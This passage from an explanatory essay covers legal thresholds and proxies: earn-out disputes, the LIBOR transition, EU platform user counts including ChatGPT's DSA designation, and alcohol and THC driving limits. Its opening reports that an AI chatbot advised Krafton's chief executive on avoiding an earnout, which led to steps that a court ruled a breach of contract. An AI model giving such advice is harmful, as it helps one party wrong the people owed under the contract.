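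The sellers had foreseen this and obtained stronger protection than a ban on bad intent. The studio's two founders and its chief executive kept operational control, including over launch dates, as long as one of them still worked there. *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, describes what happened when Subnautica 2 was nearly ready in mid-2025. Krafton forecast a payout of $191.8 million in its base case. Krafton's chief executive asked an AI chatbot how to get out of the deal, and the company followed most of the advice. It locked the studio out of its publishing platform and then dismissed all three executives.

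In March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. It reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the measurement period by 258 days, the time he had been out of his job. The court left money damages for a second phase, but the parties settled in July. Wilson's *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* reports that the chief executive stepped down and the game's developers got larger bonuses.

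### A duty to try, and a route that closed

A seller who can't keep control may still get the buyer to promise a certain level of effort. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) made such a promise when it bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion in cash and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more, depending on ten milestones. Two were based on revenue. J&J would owe $500 million if its robotics sales reached $575 million by the end of 2022, and another $500 million if they reached $1.65 billion by the end of 2024. The other eight depended on clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

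The contract required J&J to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the FDA milestones. It defined these as the effort J&J usually gave its own "priority" devices of similar potential. Both sides understood that J&J's only comparable device was an orthopedic robot called Velys. The contract also barred J&J from acting with intent to avoid a payment and from counting the payments as a cost in its business decisions.

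J&J paid none of the $2.35 billion. Within days of the purchase, it made Auris's main robot, iPlatform, compete against Verb, a rival J&J project, in seven difficult operations. Preparing for the contest took more than 80 Auris employees away from their planned work. iPlatform won, and J&J then merged the two projects, although it had forecast internally that this would cause a one-year delay. It did not put Velys through a similar contest or merger. When J&J's chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the finance chief replied that the comparison improved once they considered what would happen to the milestone payments.

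Fortis Advisors, which represented Auris's former shareholders, sued and won just over $1 billion at trial in 2024. J&J appealed, arguing that the contract allowed it to weigh ten factors, including profitability, when deciding how hard to try. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court held that J&J could use those factors to adjust its efforts within the range it gave a priority device, but not to stop treating iPlatform as a priority.

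The sellers lost on the largest FDA milestone, worth $400 million, because the contract required clearance through "510(k) premarket notification", a fairly quick route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In August 2019 the FDA told the companies that first-generation surgical robots no longer qualified for this route, so iPlatform would need "De Novo" review, which is for new kinds of device. J&J's staff expected the change to add only about 60 days. The trial court had used the implied covenant to treat De Novo clearance as equivalent.

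The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling. It accepted that the delay was minor but found no gap in the contract to fill. The FDA had warned Auris before the sale that the 510(k) route might be unavailable, and the parties could have added a few words to cover any alternative route. The court compared the case to an older one, in which a partnership agreement barred a partner from competing in "cellular service" as federal licenses then defined it. Regulators later created licenses for a newer mobile technology, and the court refused to extend the ban to it.

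The other iPlatform milestones survived, though they also required 510(k) clearance. Once the robot had De Novo clearance for a first kind of surgery, later 510(k) applications could use the cleared robot as the point of comparison. J&J therefore still had a duty to seek the first clearance so that it could get the later ones.

The contract's wording cost the sellers $300 million in damages. The trial court had multiplied each missed payment by the chance of success that the two sides had estimated before the merger. For the $400 million milestone, the chance was 75 percent, which gives the $300 million that the reversal removed. For five others, worth $150 million each, it was 80 percent, which gives $600 million in total. The appeals court also upheld about $61 million for fraud, because J&J's chief executive had described another milestone as highly certain without disclosing a patient's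 death in a related study. With interest, the final judgment came to about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm.

### When the measure disappears

The end of the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, affected contracts covering more than $200 trillion in loans, bonds and derivatives in dollars alone, whereas the closing of the 510(k) route affected one product. LIBOR was an interest rate rather than a threshold, but it also tied what one party owed to an outside measurement. If a company borrowed at three-month LIBOR plus 2 percentage points, its payments rose and fell with the rate.

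On each London business day, a panel of large banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow from other banks without collateral. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the submissions and averaged the rest. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks borrowed much less this way, so the submissions relied more on judgment. Investigators found that traders at several banks had pushed the submissions up or down for profit. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, who then led Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, described an extreme case. For one combination of currency and loan length, the panel banks had made only 15 suitable transactions in all of 2016, yet they had to submit a rate every business day.

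Bailey announced that his agency would stop pressing banks to submit rates after 2021. Regulators later let the main dollar rates continue until June 30, 2023. That gave the market almost six years' notice, but many contracts extended past the deadline and lacked a workable fallback, a clause that names a substitute if a rate is unavailable.

Most older fallback clauses were designed for short interruptions, such as a technical failure. They typically required an agent to ask several banks for quotes and, if too few answered, to use the last published rate. If LIBOR ended permanently, banks would have little reason to answer, so a floating rate would become fixed for the rest of the contract. If the dollar rate had ended in December 2021, a bond paying three-month LIBOR would have frozen at about 0.2 percent. By mid-2023 its holders would have been losing more than 5 percentage points a year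 in interest.

Amending the contracts one by one was often impractical. A bank can renegotiate a loan with a single borrower, but a bond may have thousands of holders. Under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, changing the interest on many US bonds requires the consent of every affected holder. Any change that helps one side also costs the other money, so a borrower paying a frozen 0.2 percent has no reason to agree to a market rate.

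In March 2022, Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act, which automatically replaced LIBOR after June 2023 in contracts under US law that had no fallback, or only one that depended on LIBOR itself or on a poll of banks. The Federal Reserve chose a replacement based on the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which is calculated from actual overnight loans against US Treasury securities. SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR was, because such loans carry almost no risk, so the act added a fixed amount to make up the difference. For three-month LIBOR, that amount was 0.26161 percentage points, the median gap over five years. If the three-month rate based on SOFR is 5.25 percent, a borrower who used to pay LIBOR plus 2 points now pays 5.25 + 0.26 + 2, or about 7.51 percent.

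The act did not change contracts that already had a clear fallback, such as a bank's prime rate. If a contract let someone pick a substitute, that person could choose the Federal Reserve's rate and be protected from lawsuits over the choice. If they did not choose in time, that rate applied. The act also prevented either party from treating the change as a breach or as a reason to leave the contract.

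Congress replaced LIBOR, the measure the parties had named, with a close equivalent, something the Delaware Supreme Court refused to do for the 510(k) route. Congress could do this without shifting much value from one side to the other because there were years of data on how the old and new rates compared.

### What the clauses cost

A frozen accounting clause requires the borrower to calculate debt and earnings twice, under the new rules for its published accounts and under the old ones for its lenders. The borrower has to keep sorting new leases into categories that its published accounts may no longer use, and the lenders can't check the ratio of debt to earnings from those accounts alone. The work becomes more expensive over time because fewer of the staff have worked with the old rules.

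These costs help explain why loan and bond practice has diverged since IFRS 16 took effect. Five years into the new standard, loan agreements had largely moved away from the freeze, according to *The impact of IFRS 16 on bond and loan covenants*, by the Canadian law firm Osler. Bonds have been slower to change. A company can write new covenants into its next bond, but the old ones bind it until the earlier bonds mature or their holders agree to an amendment. Some companies have kept the old accounting rules even in new bonds, because changing the covenants could complicate the sale and would bring little benefit while the older bonds were outstanding.

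Protecting the seller in an earn-out mostly means limiting the buyer's freedom to manage. A ban on bad intent limits the buyer little, which is probably why Qinetiq accepted it and refused everything else. A promise of effort is more restrictive, and J&J's required it to keep favoring iPlatform even when its managers preferred another strategy. Krafton went further and gave up control of the studio's launch dates. A buyer who accepts such limits will usually want to pay less upfront.

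Vague promises also lead to expensive disputes. The Auris case involved more than 1.5 million documents, 78 days of depositions and ten days of trial. Parties can save money by agreeing to send calculation disputes to an arbitrator. The Delaware Supreme Court held one seller to such an agreement in February 2026, according to McCarter & English's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB*. Arbitration of this kind works well for deciding which sales count toward revenue, but is less suited to deciding whether J&J tried hard enough.

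A fallback clause takes time to negotiate and may never be needed, and the substitute is rarely a perfect match. LIBOR tended to rise when banks were in trouble, which compensated lenders for their own higher borrowing costs. SOFR doesn't tend to rise then, and the fixed amount added to it can't adjust. In late March 2020, as the pandemic disrupted markets, three-month LIBOR rose to about 1.4 percent while SOFR fell almost to zero. A bank that had already switched its loans to SOFR plus 0.26 points would have earned over a percentage point less on them while its own funding was getting more expensive.

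## User-number and turnover thresholds for online platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation on illegal and harmful content online, sets a threshold of 45 million "average monthly active recipients" in the EU, which roughly means users. The European Commission designates services that reach the threshold as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. The DSA leaves much of the method for counting recipients open.

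Designation depends on size and doesn't imply wrongdoing (Rijo, *Explaining VLOP*, 2026). It adds duties to the DSA's general rules. The company must assess the systemic risks of its service, submit to independent audits, offer users a choice of recommender system, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. It also pays a yearly fee toward the cost of supervision. Fines for breaking the DSA can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover (The Star, *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*, 2025).

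The DSA's threshold of 45 million users is 10 percent of the EU's population, which was about 447 million in 2020. The DSA requires the Commission to reset the threshold to 10 percent if the population rises or falls by at least 5 percent, or about 22 million people. The population has changed far less than that since 2020, so the threshold has stayed the same. Indexing the threshold to population suits a law concerned with how much of the public a service can reach, but it doesn't help settle disagreements over who counts as a user.

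### A presumption that companies can rebut

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), passed in the same year, uses the same threshold of 45 million users but deals with market power. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control access between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above those of competitors. The act defines a gatekeeper by a three-part standard, and a company that reaches the numbers set for each part is presumed to meet the standard.

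| Standard | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
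| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years |

The company can try to rebut the presumption, as developers can under the AI Act. The Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the thresholds, after a market investigation. The DMA's euro thresholds do not adjust automatically for inflation.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption in 2023. The Commission rejected its arguments without opening an investigation and designated it a gatekeeper. ByteDance then sued in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), it no longer disputed that it had met the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, and an annex to the DMA sets out how to count them. The parties disagreed about whether meeting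 the thresholds was enough to show that ByteDance was a gatekeeper.

ByteDance passed the first test only because of its market value. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion in all three years. ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from its business in China and was therefore a poor measure of its importance in Europe. TikTok's EU revenue was less than 5 percent of ByteDance's worldwide revenue. The Commission replied that low turnover was irrelevant, since either turnover or market value was enough.

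The General Court held that the Commission was wrong on this point. Turnover measures what a company already earns from its European users, while market value suggests what it could soon earn from them. A company with a high market value could therefore cite low turnover as part of a wider case that it is unlikely to earn much in Europe. Low turnover can't be enough by itself, because the presumption would then apply only to companies that exceeded both the turnover and market value thresholds.

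The mistake didn't change the outcome, because ByteDance's other arguments on this test failed. ByteDance could spend money earned in China on expanding in Europe, where TikTok's turnover and user numbers were growing quickly. ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not a gateway, partly because it lacked an "ecosystem" of connected services like Meta's. The court ruled that a single service can be an important gateway without one, and it dismissed the whole action in July 2024.

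The judgment also set a high standard for rebuttal, requiring a company to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. Mere doubts are not enough. The evidence doesn't have to be numerical, but it must relate directly to the thresholds, so arguments about market definition or the benefits of the company's conduct don't count. Rebuttal is still possible in practice. In February 2024 the Commission decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing search engine and Edge browser, although all three had met the thresholds.

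### Who counts as a user

Under the DSA, by contrast, a platform with 45 million users can't avoid designation by proving that it is harmless. It can only dispute the user count or its legal category. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed both.

About 83 million people a month used Zalando's site. Some of the products came from Zalando itself and others from outside sellers in its partner program. Only the partner program made the site an "online platform" under the DSA, because the definition covers services that store and publish information supplied by others. Zalando therefore wanted to count only the users of the partner program. It had no direct record of them, so it used the program's share of sales as an estimate. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the calculation:

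83.3 million users × 37 percent of sales ≈ 30.8 million

That would have put Zalando well below the threshold. The Commission used the full 83 million, and in September 2025 the General Court agreed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025), a press release on the ruling, an active recipient is anyone exposed to outside sellers' information, such as product names, descriptions and photographs, whether or not they buy anything. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same product, the site showed a single page for both, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as a size. Since Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen outside sellers' information, the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it.

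A share of sales is a poor guide to how many people saw partner products. Suppose 37 percent of the products that visitors looked at came from partners, in line with sales, and each visitor looked at two products a month, chosen independently. The chance that neither came from a partner is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40 percent. The other 60 percent of visitors, about 50 million people, would have seen at least one partner product. That is above the threshold, and most people who shop for clothes online look at more than two items. The Commission's 83 million was probably more accurate than Zalando's 31 million.

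Zalando also argued that the threshold was too uncertain to be lawful without a counting method, and that the number of users was the wrong way to identify dangerous platforms. The DSA lets the Commission issue a detailed counting method, but the Commission had not done so, and companies used different ones. When the case began, Pinsent Masons reported that Zalando's co-chief executive, Robert Gentz, complained that the Commission had designated his company based on visitors and others based on users.

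The court rejected these arguments too. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that the DSA makes each company responsible for choosing a reliable counting method that doesn't underestimate its users. If competitors undercounted, they were breaking the law, but that didn't make the law unclear. The court also accepted the number of users as a proxy for risk, because a marketplace with 45 million users can expose much of the population to dangerous or illegal products. A company may still count only the people who saw outside sellers' information if it can reliably identify them.

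Under this ruling, a company with poor records may have a higher user count than one with the same users and good records. This gives companies a reason to measure properly, and also to move outside sellers to separate pages, where they could more easily exclude some visitors from the count.

Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on November 13, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). It argues that its curated shop poses no systemic risk and that the ruling leaves the counting method uncertain (MLex, *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA*, 2025). In November 2025, the General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to the designation of its own store (*Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission*, 2025).

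### A lawful method in the wrong legal form

On September 10, 2025, one week after the Zalando ruling, the General Court ruled against the Commission in two other cases about user counts. Meta and TikTok had challenged their supervisory fees for 2023. Each designated service's fee must be proportionate to its number of users, so the fee depends on the exact number, not just on whether it is above 45 million.

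Suppose two services each have 100 million users, but one reports 120 million and the other 80 million because they count differently. Both figures are far above the threshold, so the difference doesn't affect their designation. But if the services split a fee in proportion to the reported figures, the first pays 60 percent instead of 50.

The Commission tried to prevent this by calculating all the user numbers itself. It applied one method to every service, using data from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and described the method in an annex to each fee decision. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures that companies reported and asked for more information where it had doubts, because otherwise the user count for designation would differ from the one for the fee. TikTok also argued that the Commission had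 no power to introduce a counting method through a fee decision.

The Commission replied that designation and fees were separate procedures with different purposes. It said that companies' own figures were hard to compare and that some companies had claimed confidentiality for their methods. It also said that the annex merely explained how the Commission had processed the data.

The General Court accepted the common method and the outside data. The fee depends on each service's size relative to the others, and the Commission had good reason to doubt that the companies' own figures were consistent. But the court annulled the fee decision because the Commission had put the method in the wrong kind of legal act. The DSA requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for fees in a delegated act, a general rule that supplements the law. Before adopting one, the Commission must consult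 experts from the member states, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can object before it takes effect. The fee decision was an implementing act, which doesn't go through those checks.

At the hearing, the Commission argued that a detailed method in a delegated act might need updating every year as new ways of estimating users appeared. This is a real drawback of fixing a method in law, but the court pointed out that the DSA's preamble gives market and technical change as the reason for using delegated acts. The eucrim summary of *Case T-055/24* reports the same conclusion in Meta's case.

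The two sets of rulings are consistent because the DSA says the Commission "may" adopt a counting method for designation but "shall" adopt one for fees. The court therefore didn't treat the lack of a method for designation as a flaw in the law. Even so, the court held in the TikTok case that "active recipients" must mean the same thing throughout the DSA, while the Zalando ruling lets each company choose how to count them. Other authorities also rely on the count, including Ireland's media regulator, which uses it to set some of its levies.

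Meta and TikTok didn't get their money back immediately. The court had found no error in the duty to pay a fee, and refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision. The court therefore kept the fee decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. A Commission spokesperson told The Star that the Commission would use the time to adopt a delegated act and new fee decisions. New actions against the fees by Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat became public in March 2026. Their objections again include the user figures, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

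### ChatGPT as a search engine

The size of ChatGPT's user count was never in serious doubt. Online search engines must publish their average number of EU users at least every six months, and OpenAI does so for ChatGPT search, the chatbot's web search feature. Search Engine Land reported the figure for March 2025, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) gives the next one, and Search Engine Journal reported the one after that. The latest is on OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

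| Six months ending | Average monthly recipients in the EU | Multiple of the 45 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 30, 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 31, 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 30, 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

The six-month average delayed when ChatGPT search officially passed the threshold. The average for the period before the table begins was only 11.2 million. With growth that fast, ChatGPT search probably had more than 45 million users in March 2025 alone, although the average was still 8 percent below the threshold. The Federal Reserve's four-quarter average had a similar effect on Silicon Valley Bank.

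The question of ChatGPT's legal category caused a longer delay. The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT often writes an answer instead of returning a list of links, and people also use it to write code or draft letters. Verfassungsblog argued in February 2026 that the Commission should look at what the service does for its users and treat it as a search engine. Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the question in April. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it can direct people to websites on request, but that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

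On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors, mental well-being and elections, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The deadline falls about 15 months after OpenAI first published a user figure above the threshold. The Commission also designated Reddit and Roblox that day, bringing the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

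OpenAI counted the users of ChatGPT's search feature separately from those of the rest of the service, which Zalando couldn't do for part of its own. This made no difference to the designation, since search alone was well over the threshold, but the method could matter for a smaller chatbot. ChatGPT can search the web without the user asking it to, so the developer of a similar product could lower its count by making the chatbot search less often, even if the same people kept using it for the same purposes.

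It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes them as applying to ChatGPT's search function, which only some of its users use. But the designation simply names ChatGPT, and Il Sole 24 Ore noted that the Commission could apply the DSA to the search features alone or to the whole service. Under the narrower reading, the new duties would apply when ChatGPT answers a medical question by searching the web, but not when it answers the same question from the model's training.

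## Alcohol and cannabis limits for drivers

Zalando and the European Commission disagreed about how to count users. Limits for drivers are less open to such disputes because a laboratory can measure the alcohol or THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, in a blood sample. The law targets impairment, a reduced ability to drive safely, but no instrument measures it, so blood concentration serves as a proxy. This proxy works well for alcohol but badly for THC, although some states have written the two limits in much the same form.

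### The evidence for blood alcohol

Blood alcohol concentration (BAC) is the number of grams of alcohol in 100 milliliters of blood. Researchers usually estimate it from a breath sample. Robert Borkenstein of Indiana University led the study that first firmly linked BAC to crashes. It ran in Grand Rapids, Michigan, from July 1962 to June 1963, and he published the results in 1964.

*Alcohol and Road Accidents* (Allsop, 1966) describes how Borkenstein's team collected its data. The team breath-tested as many drivers in crashes as it could reach. To find out how much alcohol was normal in the city's traffic, it also drew 2,000 cards at random from a file of 27,000 earlier crashes. For each card, the team stopped four vehicles at the place of the crash, at the same hour and on the same day of the week. This produced alcohol readings for 5,985 crash drivers and 7,590 controls.

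Comparing the two groups shows how crash risk rises with BAC. Below a BAC of 0.01, there were 4,992 crash drivers and 6,756 controls, or 0.74 crash drivers for each control. Between 0.10 and 0.11, there were 54 crash drivers and 14 controls, or 3.9 for each control. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives an odds ratio of about 5.2, so drivers in that range were roughly five times as likely to crash as sober ones. At 0.11 and above, the odds ratio was about 10.

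Drivers with blood alcohol levels between 0.01 and 0.05 crashed slightly less often than sober drivers. Allsop attributed this to badly matched groups, because frequent drinkers had fewer crashes than people who seldom drank and were also more likely to have some alcohol in their blood. After accounting for drinking habits, he found weak evidence that risk rises steadily even at low levels.

The excess of crash drivers first became statistically significant between 0.08 and 0.09, but this partly reflects the size of the survey, which had only 67 drivers in that range. A larger survey might have detected a higher risk at a lower level, so 0.08 may not be a natural boundary.

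The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later sponsored a more closely matched study in Virginia Beach, Virginia. For 20 months, research teams went to crashes at all hours. A week after each crash, they returned to the same place at the same time of day and recruited two drivers going in the same direction for every driver in the crash. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) reports breath tests from 3,353 crash drivers and 6,868 controls. After adjustment for age and gender, drivers at 0.05 were 2.07 times as likely to crash as sober drivers, those at 0.08 were 3.93 times as likely, and those at 0.15 were about 12 times as likely.

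These figures come from a smooth curve fitted to all the readings. Only 18 crash drivers and 23 controls had readings between 0.05 and 0.08, too few to show a significant difference by themselves, so the estimate for 0.05 relies on the much clearer pattern at higher levels. The multiples are also less certain than two decimal places suggest. At 0.10, the new curve gives a relative risk of 5.64, while the model from an earlier US study gives 2.66.

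The general shape of Borkenstein's risk curve has held up well, though. In *Grand Rapids Effects Revisited*, Krüger, Kazenwadel and Vollrath compared German drivers who had caused crashes in 1993 with drivers in a roadside survey. Their curve closely resembled Borkenstein's from three decades earlier, and both showed about 25 times a sober driver's risk at a blood alcohol level of around 0.15. The German risk was somewhat higher at most lower levels, which they thought might be due to more complex traffic.

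### From 0.10 to 0.05

A per se limit makes it an offense to drive at or above a stated concentration, even if no one can show that the driver was impaired. California and Illinois lowered their blood alcohol limits from 0.10 to 0.08. According to NHTSA's *Evaluation of Utah’s .05 BAC Per Se Law* (2022), the agency's studies of those two states helped persuade others, and every state eventually adopted 0.08. In 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that every state lower its limit to 0.05 (Traffic Safety Pulse News, *NHTSA study shows impact of .05 BAC*). Utah was the first to do so, under a law that its governor signed in March 2017 and that took effect on December 30, 2018.

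Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues (2022), in the full NHTSA report of the same name, compared 2016, the last full year before the vote, with 2019. Fatal crashes per mile driven fell by 19.8 percent in Utah and by 5.6 percent in the rest of the country. Utah's arrests for exceeding the alcohol limit, which opponents had feared would jump, fell from 8,828 to 8,512.

The law's share of the improvement is harder to determine. Thomas and colleagues used crash records from before the vote to project crash rates without the law. In 2019 the rate of crashes in which a driver tested positive for alcohol was 8.9 percent below the projection, but the rate for all crashes was 9.6 percent below it. Most of those crashes involved sober drivers, so a drink-driving law can't easily explain the similar fall. Much of the improvement also came in the 21 months before the law took effect. Some of that may have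 been anticipation, since 26.6 percent of drinkers surveyed in 2018 thought the limit was already 0.05. There were too few fatal crashes for the same month-by-month analysis.

Alcohol-related road deaths in Utah later rose, from 27 in 2019 to 67 in 2022, before falling to 47 in 2023, according to *Report on Utahs 0.05 BAC Law* (2024). Total road deaths rose far less, by 29 percent from 2019 to 2022. The pandemic makes these figures hard to interpret, but the first-year result probably overstates the law's lasting effect.

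Krüger and colleagues argued that lowering the limit from 0.08 to 0.05 would achieve little, because drivers below 0.08 accounted for only about 4 percent of the crashes attributable to alcohol in their data. That calculation assumes that a lower limit affects only people between the old limit and the new one. In Utah in 2019, the shares of crash drivers above 0.05 and above 0.15 were both 22.5 percent below projection. If the law caused any of this difference, it did so partly by changing heavy drinkers' habits. In a state survey, 22.1 percent of drinkers reported changing their behavior, most often by arranging a ride home.

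Choosing between blood alcohol limits of 0.08 and 0.05 therefore means deciding how much risk to allow and how many people to restrict. Both sides can argue from the same risk curve for alcohol, but no such curve exists for cannabis.

### THC in the blood

By 2016, Washington and Montana had per se limits of 5 nanograms of THC per milliliter of blood (ng/mL), according to AAA (2016), the American motorists' association. Nevada and Ohio used 2, Pennsylvania used 1, and twelve states prohibited any amount. Colorado also chose 5 but gave the number less legal force. A 2015 proposal in Illinois would have set the limit at 15. The enacted and proposed numbers ranged from 1 to 15, which suggests that lawmakers had little evidence to guide their choice.

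The main difficulty with a cannabis limit is that the level of THC in the blood falls while the drug is still acting. Alcohol mixes with water, and its level in the blood roughly follows its level in the brain. THC dissolves in fat, so it moves quickly out of the blood into the brain and other fatty tissue. *An Evaluation of Data from Drivers Arrested for Driving Under the Influence* (Logan, Kacinko and Beirness, 2016), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, cites experiments in which occasional users fell below 5 ng/mL within one to two hours of smoking, and frequent users within three to four. People in such experiments could feel the effects for up to three and a half hours after smoking cannabis and up to eight hours after eating it.

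The police also need time to get a blood sample. In the cases Logan and colleagues studied, the average time between arrest and blood draw was 74 minutes. In Colorado cases of vehicular homicide and assault, the median time from police dispatch to blood draw was two hours. An occasional user could be well above 5 ng/mL while driving but below it by the time blood is drawn. This is more likely if the driver is stopped in a remote area than near a clinic.

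To find out whether any limit would work, Logan and colleagues compared 602 arrested drivers who had THC and no other drug in their blood with 349 drug-free controls. Specially trained officers had given both groups roadside tests, such as walking a line and turning, standing on one leg, and touching the nose with a finger. Cannabis clearly affected performance. On the walk-and-turn test, 55.5 percent of the controls made no errors, compared with 6 percent of the arrested drivers.

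Among the arrested drivers, however, those with more THC did not do noticeably worse. The amount of THC had almost no correlation with errors on the walk-and-turn or one-leg tests, and only a weak one with misses on the finger-to-nose test. Logan and colleagues then tried six possible limits on both groups together, counting a driver as impaired after failing at least one standard sobriety test. Five of the six show the pattern:

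| THC limit | Impaired drivers at or above it | Unimpaired drivers at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ng/mL | 80.4% | 29.8% |
| 2 ng/mL | 72.3% | 24.8% |
| 3 ng/mL | 60.1% | 22.0% |
| 5 ng/mL | 39.7% | 15.8% |
| 10 ng/mL | 14.1% | 5.0% |

A THC limit of 5 ng/mL would miss about 60 percent of the drivers who failed and catch about one in six of those who passed. Logan and colleagues concluded that science could not support any numerical limit for THC.

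The 1 ng/mL limit looks best, but this result shows very little about the effect of concentration. All 602 arrested drivers had at least that much THC and the controls counted as having none, so the limit only separates the two groups. The sobriety tests are also a rough measure of impairment, since the percentages imply that about 35 percent of the drug-free controls failed at least one. And because the police had already judged the 602 drivers to be impaired, the sample leaves out cannabis users who drove normally. Including them might have made THC levels match performance somewhat better. The study therefore doesn't settle how cannabis affects driving, but its limitations don't provide the missing evidence for a limit of 5 ng/mL.

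The Virginia Beach study, which looked at crashes instead of roadside tests, found THC in the saliva of 7.6 percent of crash drivers and 6.1 percent of controls. The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.25, which suggests that cannabis users were about 25 percent more likely to crash. Some of that difference may be due to who the users are, since young men crash more than other people and may also use more cannabis. The odds ratio fell to 1.05 after adjustment for age, gender and ethnicity, and to 1.00, or no added risk, after adjustment for alcohol as well.

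That result doesn't show that people can drive safely while high. The margin of error around 1.00 runs from 0.83 to 1.22, so a modest increase in risk is possible. Two thirds of the crashes involved only property damage, and the study left out drivers too impaired to give consent. The saliva result recorded only whether THC was present, so it grouped people who had just smoked with people who no longer felt anything. Compton and Berning caution that drug use by drivers is not risk-free, and some pooled analyses of earlier studies estimate the risk at about twice the normal level or more. The lack of a good proxy makes the danger harder to study as well as to regulate.

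### A known and stable relation

A proxy needs a known relation to its target that is stable across people and over time. Measuring the proxy precisely does not make up for lacking that relation. A laboratory could measure a driver's THC to a tenth of a nanogram, and we would still know little about how well that person drove.

A single blood alcohol limit can work even though the same level is riskier for some drivers than for others. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) estimated that at a BAC of about 0.09, the risk of a fatal injury in a single-vehicle crash was 11.4 times the sober risk for drivers aged 35 and over, and 51.9 times for men aged 16 to 20. The risk is high even in the safest group, so a single limit catches few harmless drivers. Lawmakers can also allow for the difference, as Utah does with a limit of 0.02 for drivers under 21. They can't easily do the same for frequent and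 occasional cannabis users, because police can check a driver's age but not how often they smoke.

A limit has to remain valid over both decades and hours. Over decades, the relationship between blood alcohol and crash risk stayed similar enough that a limit based on Borkenstein's data would still make sense in Virginia Beach. Over hours, the level in the sample has to reflect the driver's condition on the road, and THC fails most clearly on this requirement.

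Drivers also have to be able to act on a legal limit. Drinkers can count their drinks and arrange a ride, but cannabis users have no practical way to know their THC level or predict what it will be when a nurse draws their blood. Logan and colleagues suggest advising people to wait four to six hours after smoking cannabis and six to eight after eating it. This advice is crude, but people can follow it. If the legal limit is still a THC level they can't estimate, it loses one of the advantages Kaplow saw in rules.

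### Proof of guilt or a permitted inference

The legal effect of a limit matters more when the limit is a weak proxy for impairment. In Washington, a blood THC reading of 5 ng/mL or more legally establishes impairment. Suppose a regular user smokes, waits three hours, drives without a mistake, passes every roadside test and then has a reading of 6 ng/mL. The driver can dispute the accuracy of the blood test, but cannot argue that they were unimpaired despite the reading.

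In Colorado the same reading creates what AAA calls a "permissible inference". Jurors may conclude from it that the driver was under the influence, but they don't have to, and the good driving and the roadside tests count as evidence against that conclusion. Logan and colleagues instead describe the Colorado rule as a rebuttable presumption, like the EU's for gatekeepers. A rebuttable presumption is normally stronger than a permissible inference, because jurors must accept it unless the driver offers evidence against it.

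With a conclusive limit, a trial doesn't have to examine how each person drove. This loses little accuracy for alcohol, because nearly everyone at 0.08 is impaired, but for THC it means convicting some people who drove safely. A permitted inference reduces that risk but also removes much of the certainty that makes a numerical limit attractive. It is unclear how much the choice changes verdicts. Smith, Turturici and colleagues (2019) noted in *Assessing the Feasibility of Evaluating the Legal Implications of Marijuana Per Se* that relatively little was known about the effect of THC limits on court outcomes.

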